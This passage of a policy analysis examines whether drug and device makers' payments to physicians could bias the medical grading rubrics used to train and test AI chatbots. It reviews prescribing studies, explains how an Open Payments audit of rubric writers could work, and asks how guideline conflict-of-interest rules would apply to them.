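| Denosumab, a bone drug, in a form of prostate cancer where guidelines discourage it | 9,799 | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
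| White-cell boosters with chemotherapy that carries little risk of infection | 271,485 | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel in place of cheaper paclitaxel | 86,394 | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| A branded drug when a generic or close copy exists | 13,386 | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

*Differences in the percentage of patients who received the drug, with 95 percent intervals for the comparison within oncologists.*

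The first three differences shrink considerably, and the one for white-cell boosters nearly disappears, so selection clearly explains much of the original pattern. But differences remain for denosumab and nab-paclitaxel, for which the median payments were small, at $63 and $89. The within-oncologist figures may also be too low. If a company persuaded an oncologist to use its drug years ago and he has used it steadily since, this method treats his habit as a fixed trait and attributes none of it to the payments.

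In the fourth row, oncologists who received payments used fewer branded drugs, the opposite of the expected effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that academic centres might explain this, since payments are more common there and the centres often switch early to cheaper copies. The association disappears when each oncologist's prescribing is compared only with their own, which fits that explanation.

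Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, linked payments from 2013 to 2015 with Medicare prescriptions. They tracked physicians' prescribing month by month before and after a payment, adjusting for how much of each drug each physician usually prescribed. Physicians prescribed more of the drug in the months just after they were paid. Before the payment, their prescribing had followed the same trend as that of physicians who received no payment.

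This is hard to explain if companies merely reward physicians who already favor a drug, because a long-standing preference should show up before the lunch as well as after it. But a physician might accept an invitation in the same month she becomes interested in a drug, and then her interest would lead to both the lunch and the prescriptions. Only random assignment of payments would rule this out completely, and such a trial is unlikely.

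Selection probably accounts for much of the raw association, and payments probably have a smaller effect of their own. This distinction matters less for rubrics than for deciding whether to ban industry-paid meals. Suppose the maker of Brand X pays only physicians who already prefer Brand X. Ending the payments would not change their opinions, but a developer could still use the payments to identify physicians who are likely to award Brand X seven points instead of four.

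### The case for industry ties

Physicians with industry ties often know a drug best. They may have run its trials, treated the first patients and seen its side effects firsthand. *Interaction between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, a literature review for policymakers, describes professional meetings, research and product development with companies as important opportunities to advance medical knowledge and patient care. In an early draft of *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2017) write that defenders of such ties cite the need to educate physicians about changing drugs.

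A developer that turned away every cardiologist who had consulted for a valve maker might lose the people who know which complication to watch for in the first month. A less experienced rubric writer with no conflicts could miss that complication.

Some evidence supports this defence. Carey and colleagues found that payments left the quality of the drugs prescribed largely unchanged. When five major drugs lost their patents, physicians who had taken money from the makers moved patients to generics as quickly as other physicians did. The cardiology study by Ellenbogen and colleagues also cites a working paper on leadless pacemakers, which found that manufacturers' payments greatly increased use where the device was indicated, but only slightly where the indication was unclear. If that holds up, the payments mostly spread the device to patients who could benefit from it.

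The cancer study is harder to reconcile with the defence. If industry contact taught oncologists when a drug is worth using, those with recent payments should have used less denosumab where guidelines discourage it, but they used more. Mitchell and colleagues think the meals may matter mainly because of what physicians hear there. An oncologist at a sponsored dinner may learn that the drug has broad approval for solid tumours without learning that it doesn't help this group of patients, an omission that benefits the company.

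Wider research has generally found similar results. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* systematically reviewed 19 studies of contacts such as sales visits and sponsored courses. In 15 of them, these contacts were consistently associated with inappropriate increases in prescribing, lower prescribing quality, higher costs or a combination of these.

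The argument from expertise also applies to only a small share of the physicians who receive payments. All of the 51,851 physicians who received payments related to long-acting insulin in 2016 were given food or drink, with a median value of $15 per payment. Only 645, or about 1 percent, received speaking fees, though those fees made up more than half of the $22.3 million total. Some of the 645 may be the experts the defenders have in mind, but accepting a meal is not evidence of expertise.

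The best reply to the defence is that a developer can use an expert's knowledge without letting her decide everything. The cardiologist who consulted for the valve maker can explain the first-month complication to a colleague without ties, who then writes the criterion and sets its points. This is less convenient than having the cardiologist write it, and a very small field may have no suitable colleague.

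### How far the evidence applies to rubric writers

Rubrics resemble guidelines in content, but physicians write them more like editorials. A guideline panel usually works from a literature review and has members who can object. A rubric writer may draft alone and from memory, with a colleague looking over the result later. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that opinion pieces showed a stronger association because their writers have more room for interpretation, as does a rubric writer deciding between four points and seven. Opinion pieces are the closest comparison to rubrics, but their estimate has by far the widest interval in the table.

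Writing rubrics quickly could increase the influence of industry payments. A physician who writes several in an afternoon will probably name whichever drug comes to mind first, and companies spend a lot of money to make that drug theirs. Speed could also reduce the influence, because a hurried writer may put "a GLP-1 drug" rather than look up the brands. None of the studies above measured the effect of speed.

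Prescribers also face restraints that rubric writers don't. A hospital may stock only the generic, an insurer may refuse to pay, and a patient may complain about the price. Such institutional controls are one possible reason payments showed no association with branded cancer drugs in the within-oncologist comparison. On the other hand, a rubric writer has no patient whose treatment depends on her choice, and other people may revise her criterion before anyone uses it.

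The developer fee has no obvious counterpart in these studies. It gives a rubric writer a reason to be careful if the developer checks for favouritism, but not if the developer rewards only speed and difficulty.

Every document in Nejstgaard and colleagues' pooled analysis of financial conflicts concerned a drug or device, but many rubrics involve no product. This is the largest difference between the two, and it means the analysis's relative risks can't apply to a whole benchmark.

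Suppose 10% of criteria involve a choice of product, and 30% of those were written by physicians with a relevant tie. If the guideline figures carried over unchanged, with 53% of recommendations favourable instead of 42%, there would be about three extra favourable criteria per thousand. The 10% and 30% are invented, and a favourable criterion isn't necessarily wrong. But all three would be among the hundred criteria about products, which apply when users ask which drug to take.

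The risk probably varies within that hundred. The association with payments almost vanished when each oncologist was compared with himself for white-cell boosters, where the recommendation against using them with low-risk chemotherapy is prominent and clear. It was strongest for denosumab, where the advice was more nuanced and less well known. Mitchell and colleagues offer this difference in the advice as a possible explanation but did not test it. If they are right, a payment is more likely to affect a criterion where guidelines leave the choice open than one that repeats well-known advice.

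A developer could test much of this with the within-oncologist design, by asking physicians to write criteria for questions about a drug whose maker pays them and about drugs whose makers don't. Colleagues who don't know about the payments would then judge how strongly each criterion favours a product. Comparing each physician's two sets of criteria would keep general generosity towards new drugs from being mistaken for favour towards the paying company. The test wouldn't settle whether the payment or the preference came first, but it would show whether the preference gets into the rubric. At the $130 an hour Mercor advertised, a hundred physicians working ten hours each would cost $130,000 in fees.

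## What an Open Payments audit of rubric writers could reveal

Anyone with a list of American rubric writers could use Open Payments to find out which of them receive industry payments. The database lists payments under each physician's name, and researchers have used it for years to check what guideline authors declare. Connecting the payments with particular criteria is much harder, because usually only the developer or its contractor knows who wrote each one.

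### What companies have to report

Companies, not physicians, file the reports. The rules are in eCFR's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests* (2013), the US government's online text of the regulation. They apply to "applicable manufacturers", businesses that operate in the United States and make at least one covered product. A product is covered if Medicare or another large public insurance programme pays for it and it needs a prescription or, for a device, approval from or notification to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company under common ownership with a manufacturer must also report if its services are integral to making or selling the product.

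The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Open Payments, a register in which manufacturers report what they give to physicians, teaching hospitals and a few other groups, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. CMS's *Open Payments Glossary* counts dentists and optometrists as physicians but excludes medical residents. One of Mercor's pools was open to final-year residents, and an auditor would find no payments to them even if they had accepted some.

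Manufacturers also don't report what they pay their own employees, so an Open Payments audit would miss the salary of a physician who works full-time at a drug company and writes rubrics in the evenings. Her financial tie is stronger than that of almost anyone else on the project.

Each report gives the amount, the date and one of 18 categories, including consulting, speaking, food, travel, research and royalties. It also gives the brand name of any product the payment relates to. This makes the register especially useful for auditing rubrics, because an auditor can see both which company bought a physician lunch and which product the lunch related to.

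Very small payments may not appear in Open Payments. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, the reporting threshold for 2026 is $13.82 per payment, unless the year's total exceeds $138.13. Ten $13 lunches from one company total $130, so the company need not report them. An eleventh raises the total to $143, and the company must then report all eleven.

The data also arrive late. CMS's *Data Overview* explains that the agency publishes each year's payments by 30 June of the following year, so a company-paid lunch in January 2026 may not appear until June 2027. Payments for research on a new product, or on a new use for an old one, can stay unpublished until the FDA approves the product or four years have passed, whichever comes first. A physician running a trial of an unapproved injection could therefore write rubrics about injections for years before her research payments were published.

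For 2025, Open Payments has records from 1,833 companies for 667,898 physicians. The total is $14.67 billion, including $9.50 billion for research. With so many physicians listed, an entry is fairly ordinary, and an auditor learns little from it without knowing who paid, how much and for what.

### Whether developer fees appear

A fee from an AI developer would not normally appear in Open Payments. The regulation doesn't mention AI developers, so this is an inference from its definition of a manufacturer and the test in CMS's *Reporting Entities*. A company that sells only subscriptions to a general chatbot makes no product that is both reimbursed by Medicare and subject to a prescription requirement or FDA review, and neither does a contractor like Mercor.

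A developer that also makes a covered device, such as software that reads heart scans, is an exception because it counts as an applicable manufacturer. But if covered products bring in less than 10 percent of its revenue, it has to report only payments related to those products. It would have to report a fee for rubrics that test the heart-scan software, but not a fee for rubrics about a child's fever.

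A drug company could also commission rubrics for its own model. If it instructs a contractor to pay cardiologists for the work, the regulation treats the money as an indirect payment from the drug company. The company must report the payment unless it doesn't know who the cardiologists are by the middle of the following year. These cardiologists would do the same job as other rubric writers but receive an industry payment instead of a developer fee.

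The absence of developer fees from Open Payments does little harm to an audit of industry payments. Every paid rubric writer receives such a fee, so the audit doesn't need the database to identify who was paid. An auditor would have to get the amounts from the developer or contractor.

### Payments linked to AI medical devices

Open Payments includes some payments from AI companies, because makers of AI medical devices have to report like other device makers. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) used the FDA's list of such devices, which includes software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays, to match firms and products to payment records. It found $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, but in 2023 it was about 1 percent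 of what device companies paid clinicians.

The payments averaged about $1,280 per clinician over seven years, and 97 percent of the clinicians received food or drink. The money was concentrated in a few specialties. About 75 percent of the heart-rhythm specialists who treat Medicare patients had received a payment linked to an AI device, and one company, Biosense Webster, paid 82.5 percent of the money in that specialty. Several reviewers from that specialty could easily have ties to the same company.

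The figures are incomplete. Bergman and colleagues could match only 95 of the 390 firms on the FDA's list, although they think most of the others made no reportable payments. When they checked a random tenth of the listed devices, their matching had correctly captured 78 percent of the devices and 89 percent of the payment value. They also left out research payments, which came to roughly $60 million. Shah told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, that they don't know how the financial ties affected use of the devices.

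The study's largest limitation for rubrics is the kind of product it covered. When it came out, the FDA had approved no device that used a large language model, and popular tools such as AI scribes, which write up consultations, did not go through FDA review. The $59.3 million therefore can't be used to estimate what chatbot developers pay physicians.

### What audits of guideline authors found

Audits of guideline authors compare what the authors declared with what companies reported paying them. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry*, took the authors' names from 24 American Academy of Ophthalmology guidelines. They looked up each physician in Open Payments, using specialty and location to distinguish people with the same name, and added up the payments from the disclosure period stated in each guideline.

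*Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* (Purkayastha, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did much the same for guidelines and scientific statements from the two main American heart societies. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* (Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) checked the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline.

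| Audit | Authors in the search | Period | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology (Nguyen and colleagues) | 188 author entries (66 people) | Disclosure period in each guideline | 112 (60%) |
| Cardiology (Purkayastha and colleagues) | 578 | 2014–2020, before and after publication | 169 (29%) |
| Cardiology, guidelines from 2016 on | 430 | Within two years of publication | 102 (24%) |
| Diabetes (Shigeta and colleagues) | 15 | One year before publication | 8 (53%) |
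| Diabetes, longer period | 15 | Three years before publication | 12 (80%) |

In 149 of the 188 ophthalmology entries, the physician declared no financial ties. Companies had reported payments for 81 of those 149, or 54 percent. The share of individual ophthalmologists who left something out could be quite different, because a physician who wrote several guidelines is counted once for each. For example, a nine-physician panel on the cornea wrote six of the guidelines, and all nine had payments each time, which accounts for 54 of the 112 entries with payments.

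Many of the missing sums were small. The median total for the 81 entries was $332, and 16 entries came to less than $100. An author might well forget a few lunches, but larger payments are harder to forget, and a quarter of the entries came to more than $14,600.

In cardiology, 56 of the 102 authors who received payments around the time of publication had disclosed a financial tie. Of the 46 who hadn't, 18 had received $250 or less, and 28, about a quarter of all those paid, had received more. Purkayastha and colleagues used the authors' comprehensive lists of ties, not just those declared for the particular guideline, and warn that this may make the disclosures look more complete than they were.

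The share of cardiology authors with payments, 29 percent over seven years, seems low. Ellenbogen and colleagues found payments for about 82 percent of US cardiologists in 2022 alone. The societies may favour authors with few ties, and academic cardiologists may turn down more industry-paid lunches than other cardiologists do. But the share would also look low if the search failed to find some authors in the database. An auditor of rubric writers should therefore test the matching method on physicians whose payments she already knows.

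### How the disclosure rule changes the result

Whether a physician has failed to disclose something depends on what the form asked for. The American Diabetes Association asked its authors only about the previous year, and for that period Shigeta and colleagues found just one undeclared research payment, of more than $10,000. Looking back three years added four more authors with payments, none of whom had broken the association's rule.

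The share of people with payments also depends on the denominator. Shigeta and colleagues give the shares as 32 and 48 percent of all 25 authors, but only 15 of the 25 were US physicians they could look up. Among those 15, the shares are 53 and 80 percent. Someone auditing an international group of rubric writers could make the group look much less conflicted by counting everyone outside the register as unpaid.

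Forms that ask only for "relevant" or "pertinent" ties give authors considerable discretion over what to disclose. *Most Financial Conflicts of Radiology Guideline Authors Are Undisclosed* (2024), a trade report, describes a comparison of Open Payments records with disclosures by the American College of Radiology's imaging guideline authors. Undisclosed payments made up 86.1 percent of the total value in 2019, 88.6 percent in 2021 and 56.7 percent in 2023. These are shares of dollar value, so a few large research contracts could account for much of the undisclosed amount.

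Ajay Malhotra, a Yale radiologist who worked on the research, thinks the word "pertinent" is a likely reason. He gives the example of a physician who writes a guideline on imaging for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Companies that make devices for treating aneurysms pay the physician, but the guideline doesn't include their devices. The physician may honestly decide that there is nothing to declare, but a reader might disagree.

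Minimum amounts have a similar effect. *Evaluation of Pharmaceutical Company Payments and Conflict of Interest Disclosures* (Saito, Ozaki and colleagues, 2019) examined Japanese cancer guidelines. Of the 72 people who wrote the breast cancer guideline, 54 had received payments from drug companies, but only 17 met the guideline's criteria for declaring them. Sixteen of the 17 did so. The group therefore looks highly compliant if the reader counts only the 17 who met the criteria, but mostly silent about its payments if the reader counts all 54 who were paid.

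Asking rubric writers to disclose only "relevant" payments would work especially poorly. A guideline author knows the topic before she fills in the form, but a rubric writer may sign up once and then receive hundreds of questions on many topics. If she signs up in March, she can't know that a question about Brand X will arrive in June. It would be easier to list all her payments at the start and let someone else judge which ones matter when the questions come in.

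### Journal peer reviewers

Rubric writers usually don't sign their work, so in this respect they are closer to journal peer reviewers than to guideline authors. *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers of Major Medical Journals* (David-Dan Nguyen, Muramaya and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reviewer lists that four leading journals published for 2022.

The lists gave names without affiliations, so two researchers independently identified each reviewer using a publications database and the national directory of US health professionals, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 7,021 names, they removed 3,257 reviewers outside the United States, 1,325 who weren't physicians and 332 they couldn't find. Merging duplicates left 1,962 physicians, and 1,155 of them (59 percent) had received industry payments between 2020 and 2022. The share was 37.6 percent in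 primary care and 73.5 percent in medical specialties such as cardiology and oncology.

The researchers did not know whether a reviewer's payments were related to the papers he reviewed. Similarly, an outsider with a list of contributors to a rubric project could report how many had received payments, but not whether a cardiologist who consults for a valve maker had written the criteria on valves.

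### Designing the audit

None of these audits covers rubric writers, but most of their methods would apply to them. An auditor would start by collecting names. An outsider could already begin with the contributors whose names are public, but they are unlikely to be a random sample. They may be more senior than the rest, and senior specialists probably receive more industry payments. For a representative result, the auditor would need the full list from the developer or contractor, including people who only edited criteria or set points.

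The next step is to match each name to the right physician. Outsiders have to rely on name, specialty and location, ideally with two people working independently. A contractor that checks medical licences can match names more reliably, because companies reporting to Open Payments must include a physician's licence number and national identifier where they can find them. The auditor should count physicians who were found but had no payments separately from those who were not found. If she counts both groups as unpaid, a careless search will make the rubric writers appear to have fewer financial conflicts.

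She would then choose a look-back period that ends when the physician drafted the criterion. Three years seems reasonable, with a one-year result alongside to show how much the length of the period matters. The developer's records would give the drafting date, but outsiders may have to count back from the dataset's release. Because of the register's delay, nobody could complete an audit of criteria from September 2026 before the summer of 2027.

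After that, the auditor would sort the payments by company and product. For the question about the 58-year-old on metformin, payments from any maker of diabetes drugs are relevant. She should note which maker paid, because a physician paid by a rival company might give Brand X too few points rather than too many. A lunch paid for by a maker of heart valves would count as unrelated. Outsiders can do this too, since the companies and products are in the public data.

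An audit should count research funding separately from speaking fees. In the diabetes audit, $21.0 million of the $22.9 million paid over three years funded research projects connected with the authors, and much of it probably went to their institutions. Adding that money to speaking fees would make a trial investigator appear to be the group's highest-paid promoter of company products.

Outsiders cannot link payments to criteria unless the developer has published who wrote what. To make that link, an auditor needs a record of who drafted each criterion, who changed its points and who deleted lines. Deletions matter because leaving the cheaper tablets out of a rubric can favour Brand X as much as adding points for it.

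The developer could do this audit without publishing anyone's name. One team could look up the payments and replace each name with a code. A second team, shown the criteria but not the payments, could record whether each criterion names a product, how many points it carries and whether the rubric mentions alternatives. A statistician would then join the two files by code.

### Comparing writers on the same topics

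A simple comparison of paid and unpaid writers could go badly wrong. Suppose that 20 percent of all criteria about obesity mention a branded drug, compared with 5 percent of criteria about blood pressure, and that payments make no difference at all. If paid writers produce two-thirds of their criteria on obesity and unpaid writers one-third, the results look like this:

| | Criteria on obesity | Criteria on blood pressure | Mentions of a branded drug |
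|---|---|---|---|
| 300 criteria by paid writers | 200 | 100 | 40 + 5 = 45 (15%) |
| 300 criteria by unpaid writers | 100 | 200 | 20 + 10 = 30 (10%) |

The paid writers mention branded drugs 50% more often, but only because they write more about obesity. (All these figures are invented.) A real audit would almost certainly have this problem, because specialists tend to write about their own field and companies pay some specialties far more than others. The auditor should compare writers from the same specialty on the same topics, preferably on the same questions.

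She also has to allow for what guidelines already recommend. If a guideline recommends one drug over others for patients with kidney disease, a criterion that rewards naming it may be correct whoever wrote it. Before comparing writers, she could sort the criteria into three groups: those where the guideline recommends the product over others, those where it lists the product as one of several options, and those where it doesn't address the choice. A difference between writers in the first group is weak evidence of favouritism. Stronger evidence would be paid writers giving Brand X eight points and unpaid writers giving it four when the guideline treats it as one of five equal options.

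Guideline panels may also have conflicts, so this adjustment could hide a bias that the rubric writers share with the panel. The auditor could report the results with and without the adjustment.

Even a clean difference wouldn't show that the payments caused it, since companies may choose physicians who already like their products.

### How many rubric writers it would take

An audit of 100 randomly chosen US rubric writers would be enough to estimate how common payments are. If 30 of them had payments, the 95 percent interval would run from about 21 to 39 percent. That is precise enough to tell whether their rate is closer to the cardiology guideline authors' 29 percent over seven years or the peer reviewers' 59 percent over three. For either comparison, the auditor would need to count the same kinds of payment over the same period.

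Detecting a difference in what paid and unpaid writers write takes much more data. Suppose paid writers mention a product in 15 percent of their criteria on a set of topics and unpaid writers in 10 percent. The auditor would need about 690 criteria from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

That calculation treats every criterion as independent, which it isn't. A physician who likes to name brands will do it repeatedly, so 20 criteria from one person carry less information than one criterion from each of 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by:

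1 + (criteria per writer − 1) × correlation between criteria by the same writer

With 20 criteria per writer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. That raises the requirement to about 1,340 criteria per group, or 67 paid and 67 unpaid writers.

| Product mentions, paid vs unpaid | Criteria per writer | Criteria per group | Writers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% vs 10% | 20 | 1,340 | 67 |
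| 15% vs 10% | 185 | 7,000 | 38 |
| 12.6% vs 10% | 20 | 4,540 | 227 |

The second row uses 185 criteria per writer, the average for HealthBench. Collecting nine times as many criteria from each person reduces the number of people needed by less than half. With a correlation of 0.05, each group needs at least about 34 writers, however much each of them writes, so recruiting more writers helps more than reading more of each writer's work.

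The third row uses a smaller difference. A rise from 10 to 15 percent is a 50 percent increase, but the pooled estimate for guidelines in Nejstgaard and colleagues' review was only 26 percent. To detect a 26 percent increase among rubric writers, the auditor would need about 227 writers in each group. OpenAI's whole network has a little over 260 physicians, many of them outside the United States. A finding of "no significant difference" from one developer would therefore be weak reassurance, and several developers or a large contractor would have to pool their records to get a clear answer.

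The groups needn't be equal in size. If 30 percent of writers have payments, an auditor who compares them with all the writers without payments needs about 160 writers in total, about 47 of them with payments, to detect the larger difference. With equal groups, she would need to check about 220 writers to find 67 with payments.

Statistics won't help much on a narrow subject, such as one class of heart drug, because one or two physicians may have written most of the criteria. The audit is more useful there for identifying criteria to review. If the physician who wrote most of the criteria on weekly injections has taken $40,000 from a company that sells one, a colleague without such ties can review those criteria in an afternoon. Identifying them requires records of who wrote each criterion, but no minimum sample size.

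### What the audit would miss

The largest gap in an Open Payments audit would be physicians outside the United States, since OpenAI recruits across 60 countries. The Japanese cancer study suggests how much work it takes to cover even one other country. Japan had no single database, so Saito and colleagues gathered separate disclosures from 78 drug companies, none of which had published a spreadsheet. They converted some files with text-recognition software, photographed others on screen because the companies had blocked copying, and checked the results against the originals.

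In Japan, 255 of 326 guideline authors (78 percent) received payments in 2016. That figure isn't directly comparable with the American ones, because the Japanese data covered fees for speaking, writing and consulting but left out meals and all payments from device makers. An international audit would have to count only the kinds of payment that every country reports, or give each country's result separately.

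Open Payments also leaves out some shareholdings, even for American physicians. Manufacturers must report stock they give a physician as payment, but not stock she buys on the open market or the dividends it pays. A rubric writer with $200,000 in shares of the company that makes Brand X could therefore look unpaid, while a colleague who accepted one $20 meal from the company would count as paid. An auditor could learn about the shares only by asking the physician who owns them.

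A look-back also misses payments that come later. Sivesind, Szeto and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmaceutical Payments to Authors of Dermatology Guidelines After Publication*, counted payments in the year a guideline came out and the year after. Of 99 authors, 56 received money from a company that makes a drug their guideline recommends, and 22 received at least $10,000. Some of this money may have arrived before publication, because the count includes the whole publication year. An author who expects speaking invitations could have a reason to please a company that hasn't yet paid her.

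This is probably less of a problem for rubric writers. A company can see who wrote a guideline, but it usually can't see who wrote a criterion, so it has little opportunity to reward the author. That would change if a developer published who wrote each criterion. An auditor could still repeat the search a year or two later with little extra work.

Finally, both the register and the matching contain errors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a company may report a payment that the physician declined or that went to her employer. A physician can dispute an entry, but if the two sides don't resolve it in time, CMS publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed. Mismatched names cause further errors. If 30 of 100 writers were paid and the auditor misses a fifth of them, the audit counts only 24 as paid and puts the other six in the unpaid group, which makes the two groups look more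 alike. The auditor should let the rubric writers check their own entries before publication, since they are most likely to notice a payment that belongs to someone else.

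## Guideline conflict rules, and how each would work for rubric writers

An audit finds a conflict only after a physician has written the criteria. Guideline bodies try to address conflicts earlier, with rules on who may join a panel, what members must declare and who may decide on a recommendation.

Two texts are the usual starting points for conflict rules. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, then a leading independent adviser on health in the United States, issued standards in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network (GIN), a worldwide association of guideline developers, published nine principles in *Guidelines International Network* (Schünemann and colleagues). Medical societies write such principles into their own policies. For example, the Canadian Association of Gastroenterology (CAG)'s *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2019) adopts all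 nine and notes that many major guideline societies have similar policies. These texts were written for guideline panels, so how they would apply to rubric writers has to be inferred.

### Declaring ties and judging which ones matter

Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, candidates for a guideline panel declare their ties in writing before appointment. They list current and planned commercial activities, intellectual and institutional interests, and any clinical services that provide a large part of their income. Before work starts, the panel discusses every member's conflicts, and each member explains how theirs could affect particular recommendations. GIN adds a standard form, which members update at each meeting and at regular intervals.

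Much of this would transfer easily to rubric writers. A contractor that already checks a physician's licence could collect a declaration in the same step. Asking about planned work would reveal payments that are not yet in Open Payments, such as fees for talks a physician has agreed to give next spring. Asking about clinical income would identify a radiologist who earns money from screening.

The scope of the declaration is harder to apply to rubric writers. Guideline candidates declare only interests that bear on the guideline's subject. Rubric writers don't know their topics in advance, so they would have to declare every industry payment and update the list with each new project. Writers who work alone also have no group discussion. They could instead attach a short note to a criterion, such as "I have given paid talks for this drug's maker", though a reviewer in a hurry might skip it.

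Someone then has to judge which ties matter. The GIN paper cites an American Thoracic Society definition, under which a conflict exists if "an independent observer might reasonably question" whether personal gain motivated a professional's decision. A physician can therefore have a conflict even if she believes personal gain didn't influence her. For rubrics, the developer's staff could link each company to its products and each product to a list of topics, then compare those topics with a question before assigning it to a physician.

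This works for the 58-year-old on metformin, whose question is clearly about diabetes drugs. It works less well when a product comes up unexpectedly. A user may write only "I'm tired all the time", and a physician who receives fees from a maker of sleep-apnoea devices may award six points for suggesting a sleep study. A developer would need to check the rubric again after drafting, perhaps by searching each criterion for products, tests and procedures connected with the writer's declared ties.

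### Divestment

The Institute of Medicine also expects panel members to sell investments that they or their families hold in companies the guideline could affect, and not to take part in those companies' marketing or serve on their advisory boards.

A guideline panel member has to sell only the shares related to one subject. A rubric writer who covers all of medicine would have to sell most of her healthcare shares for a contract that may last three months. Few physicians would agree, and the developer would gain little, since giving the questions that affect her shares to someone else should be enough. The rule on marketing would work better for rubric writers. A physician who currently gives promotional talks for Brand X shouldn't write the diabetes rubric, and a developer could put that in her contract.

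### Limits on members, chairs and funders

Panels without conflicts are preferable under both texts, but the Institute of Medicine accepts that some panels can't do their work without conflicted specialists. In that case, those specialists should be no more than a minority of the panel, and the chair should have no conflict.

A limit of this kind isn't meaningful for a rubric with one writer, so the developer has to apply it to a larger group. The choice of group can determine whether the limit is met. Suppose 52 of a developer's 260 physicians, or 20 percent, have ties to makers of diabetes drugs, which is well within the limit. If eight physicians write all the criteria on weekly injections and six of them are among the 52, three-quarters of the people writing on that subject have ties. A useful limit would therefore apply to each topic separately and count everyone who can change a criterion's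 points.

The physician who leads a rubric project, settles disputes and writes the instructions for assigning points has the role closest to that of a guideline panel's chair. Her judgment can affect thousands of criteria, so the rule on chairs matters more for her than any rule does for a single writer. It would also be easy to follow, because a developer has few such positions to fill. If a chair's conflict is unavoidable, GIN calls for a co-chair without conflicts to lead the panel.

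The rule on funders fits rubric writing worst. The Institute of Medicine says funders should have no role in developing a guideline. An AI developer pays for the rubrics, chooses the questions and owns the model, so the rule, applied literally, would stop it from writing rubrics for its own products. A weaker version could deny the developer's drug industry partners any say over the criteria. GIN's last principle calls for an oversight committee, and a developer could appoint outsiders to one so that its own staff don't judge the company's business ties.

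### Recusal

GIN lets experts with relevant conflicts discuss individual topics, as long as the panel hears a balance of opinion. But no member with a direct financial conflict may help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

The direction and strength of a guideline recommendation have close equivalents in rubrics. A criterion's direction is whether it earns or loses points, and its strength is the number of points. A cardiologist who consults for a valve maker could still advise a colleague, but she could not decide that recommending the valve earns eight points.

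Recusal is easier to arrange for rubrics than for guidelines. A guideline panel works together for months, and recusing half of its members may leave too few to reach a decision. Rubrics are separate jobs, so software can send them to different people. But the conflicted physician would have to hand over the whole question, because if she stepped back only from the Brand X line, she could still leave cheaper tablets out of the rest of the rubric.

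### Publication

GIN wants members' interests to be public and easy for a guideline's users to find. A guideline can list them next to its authors, and a public benchmark could put them in its documentation. But rubrics that a developer uses only in training may have no published document, and someone reading a chatbot's answer can't see which rubrics shaped it.

Even the Institute of Medicine's strict guideline standards keep the authorship of outside reviews confidential unless the reviewers waive that protection. These reviewers comment on a draft, and the panel must record in writing why it did or did not follow their comments. A physician who only comments on a rubric has a similar role, so this standard is a precedent for leaving her name out, but a physician who sets the points is more like a panel member.

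### The case for treating both groups alike

Guidelines and training rubrics can both affect very many patients, most of whom will never learn who wrote them. A guideline usually reaches patients through a physician, who can disagree with it or look up what its authors declared, but a chatbot's user may read the answer with no physician involved. If training on the diabetes rubric taught a model to recommend Brand X, the user would see a confident suggestion and nothing about the physician who wrote the rubric.

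The same physician may also both sit on a guideline panel and write rubrics. On a panel about diabetes drugs, she would declare her speaking fees from the maker of Brand X and would have no say in how strongly the panel recommends it. If she then gives Brand X seven points in a rubric, she is making much the same judgment with the same financial tie. A rule that covers only the panel needs to be justified by some difference between guidelines and rubrics.

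A rubric criterion has much less authority than a guideline recommendation. Physicians cite guidelines to defend their decisions, and guidelines can influence what insurers cover, but nobody cites a rubric criterion for these purposes. This is a good reason for lighter rules when a developer uses rubrics only to compare models, because a single criterion hardly changes the overall score. It is a weaker reason in training, where a reward changes the model whether or not anyone respects the rubric. A developer also can't be sure that a public test will be used only for testing, since Lan and colleagues trained their models on HealthBench questions.

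Most criteria also name no product, so checking financial ties for all of them would waste a lot of effort on topics like fevers and sprained ankles. This is a reason to check ties only on topics where products compete. Each physician would still declare her ties once, and most of her questions would need no further check. The topic should determine whether to check, because a criterion's wording can't show what it leaves out.

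Recruitment is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer has ten cardiologists and wants two without industry payments, one to write and one to review. If each has the 82 percent chance of a payment that Ellenbogen and colleagues found, the developer would have fewer than two about 44 percent of the time. But if the rule covers only ties to companies that sell something relevant to the question, and 30 percent of the cardiologists have such a tie, that chance falls to about 1 in 7,000.

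The 30 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the cardiologists' ties are unrelated. In heart-rhythm medicine, where one company made most of the payments linked to AI devices, the risk of a shortage would be higher than calculated. If there were a shortage, a developer could recruit rubric writers from neighbouring specialties, or use the specialist only as an adviser.

Publishing names would also expose contractors. Angry users might contact them, and drug companies would learn which physicians to try to influence. Some physicians would rather not tell their hospital that they also train AI models. These are good arguments against a public list, but none of them applies to a private declaration, which the developer or contractor can keep confidential.

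### Whether disclosure can backfire

A more basic objection is that disclosure may have no effect, or may make advice worse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure, so the objection matters well beyond rubrics.

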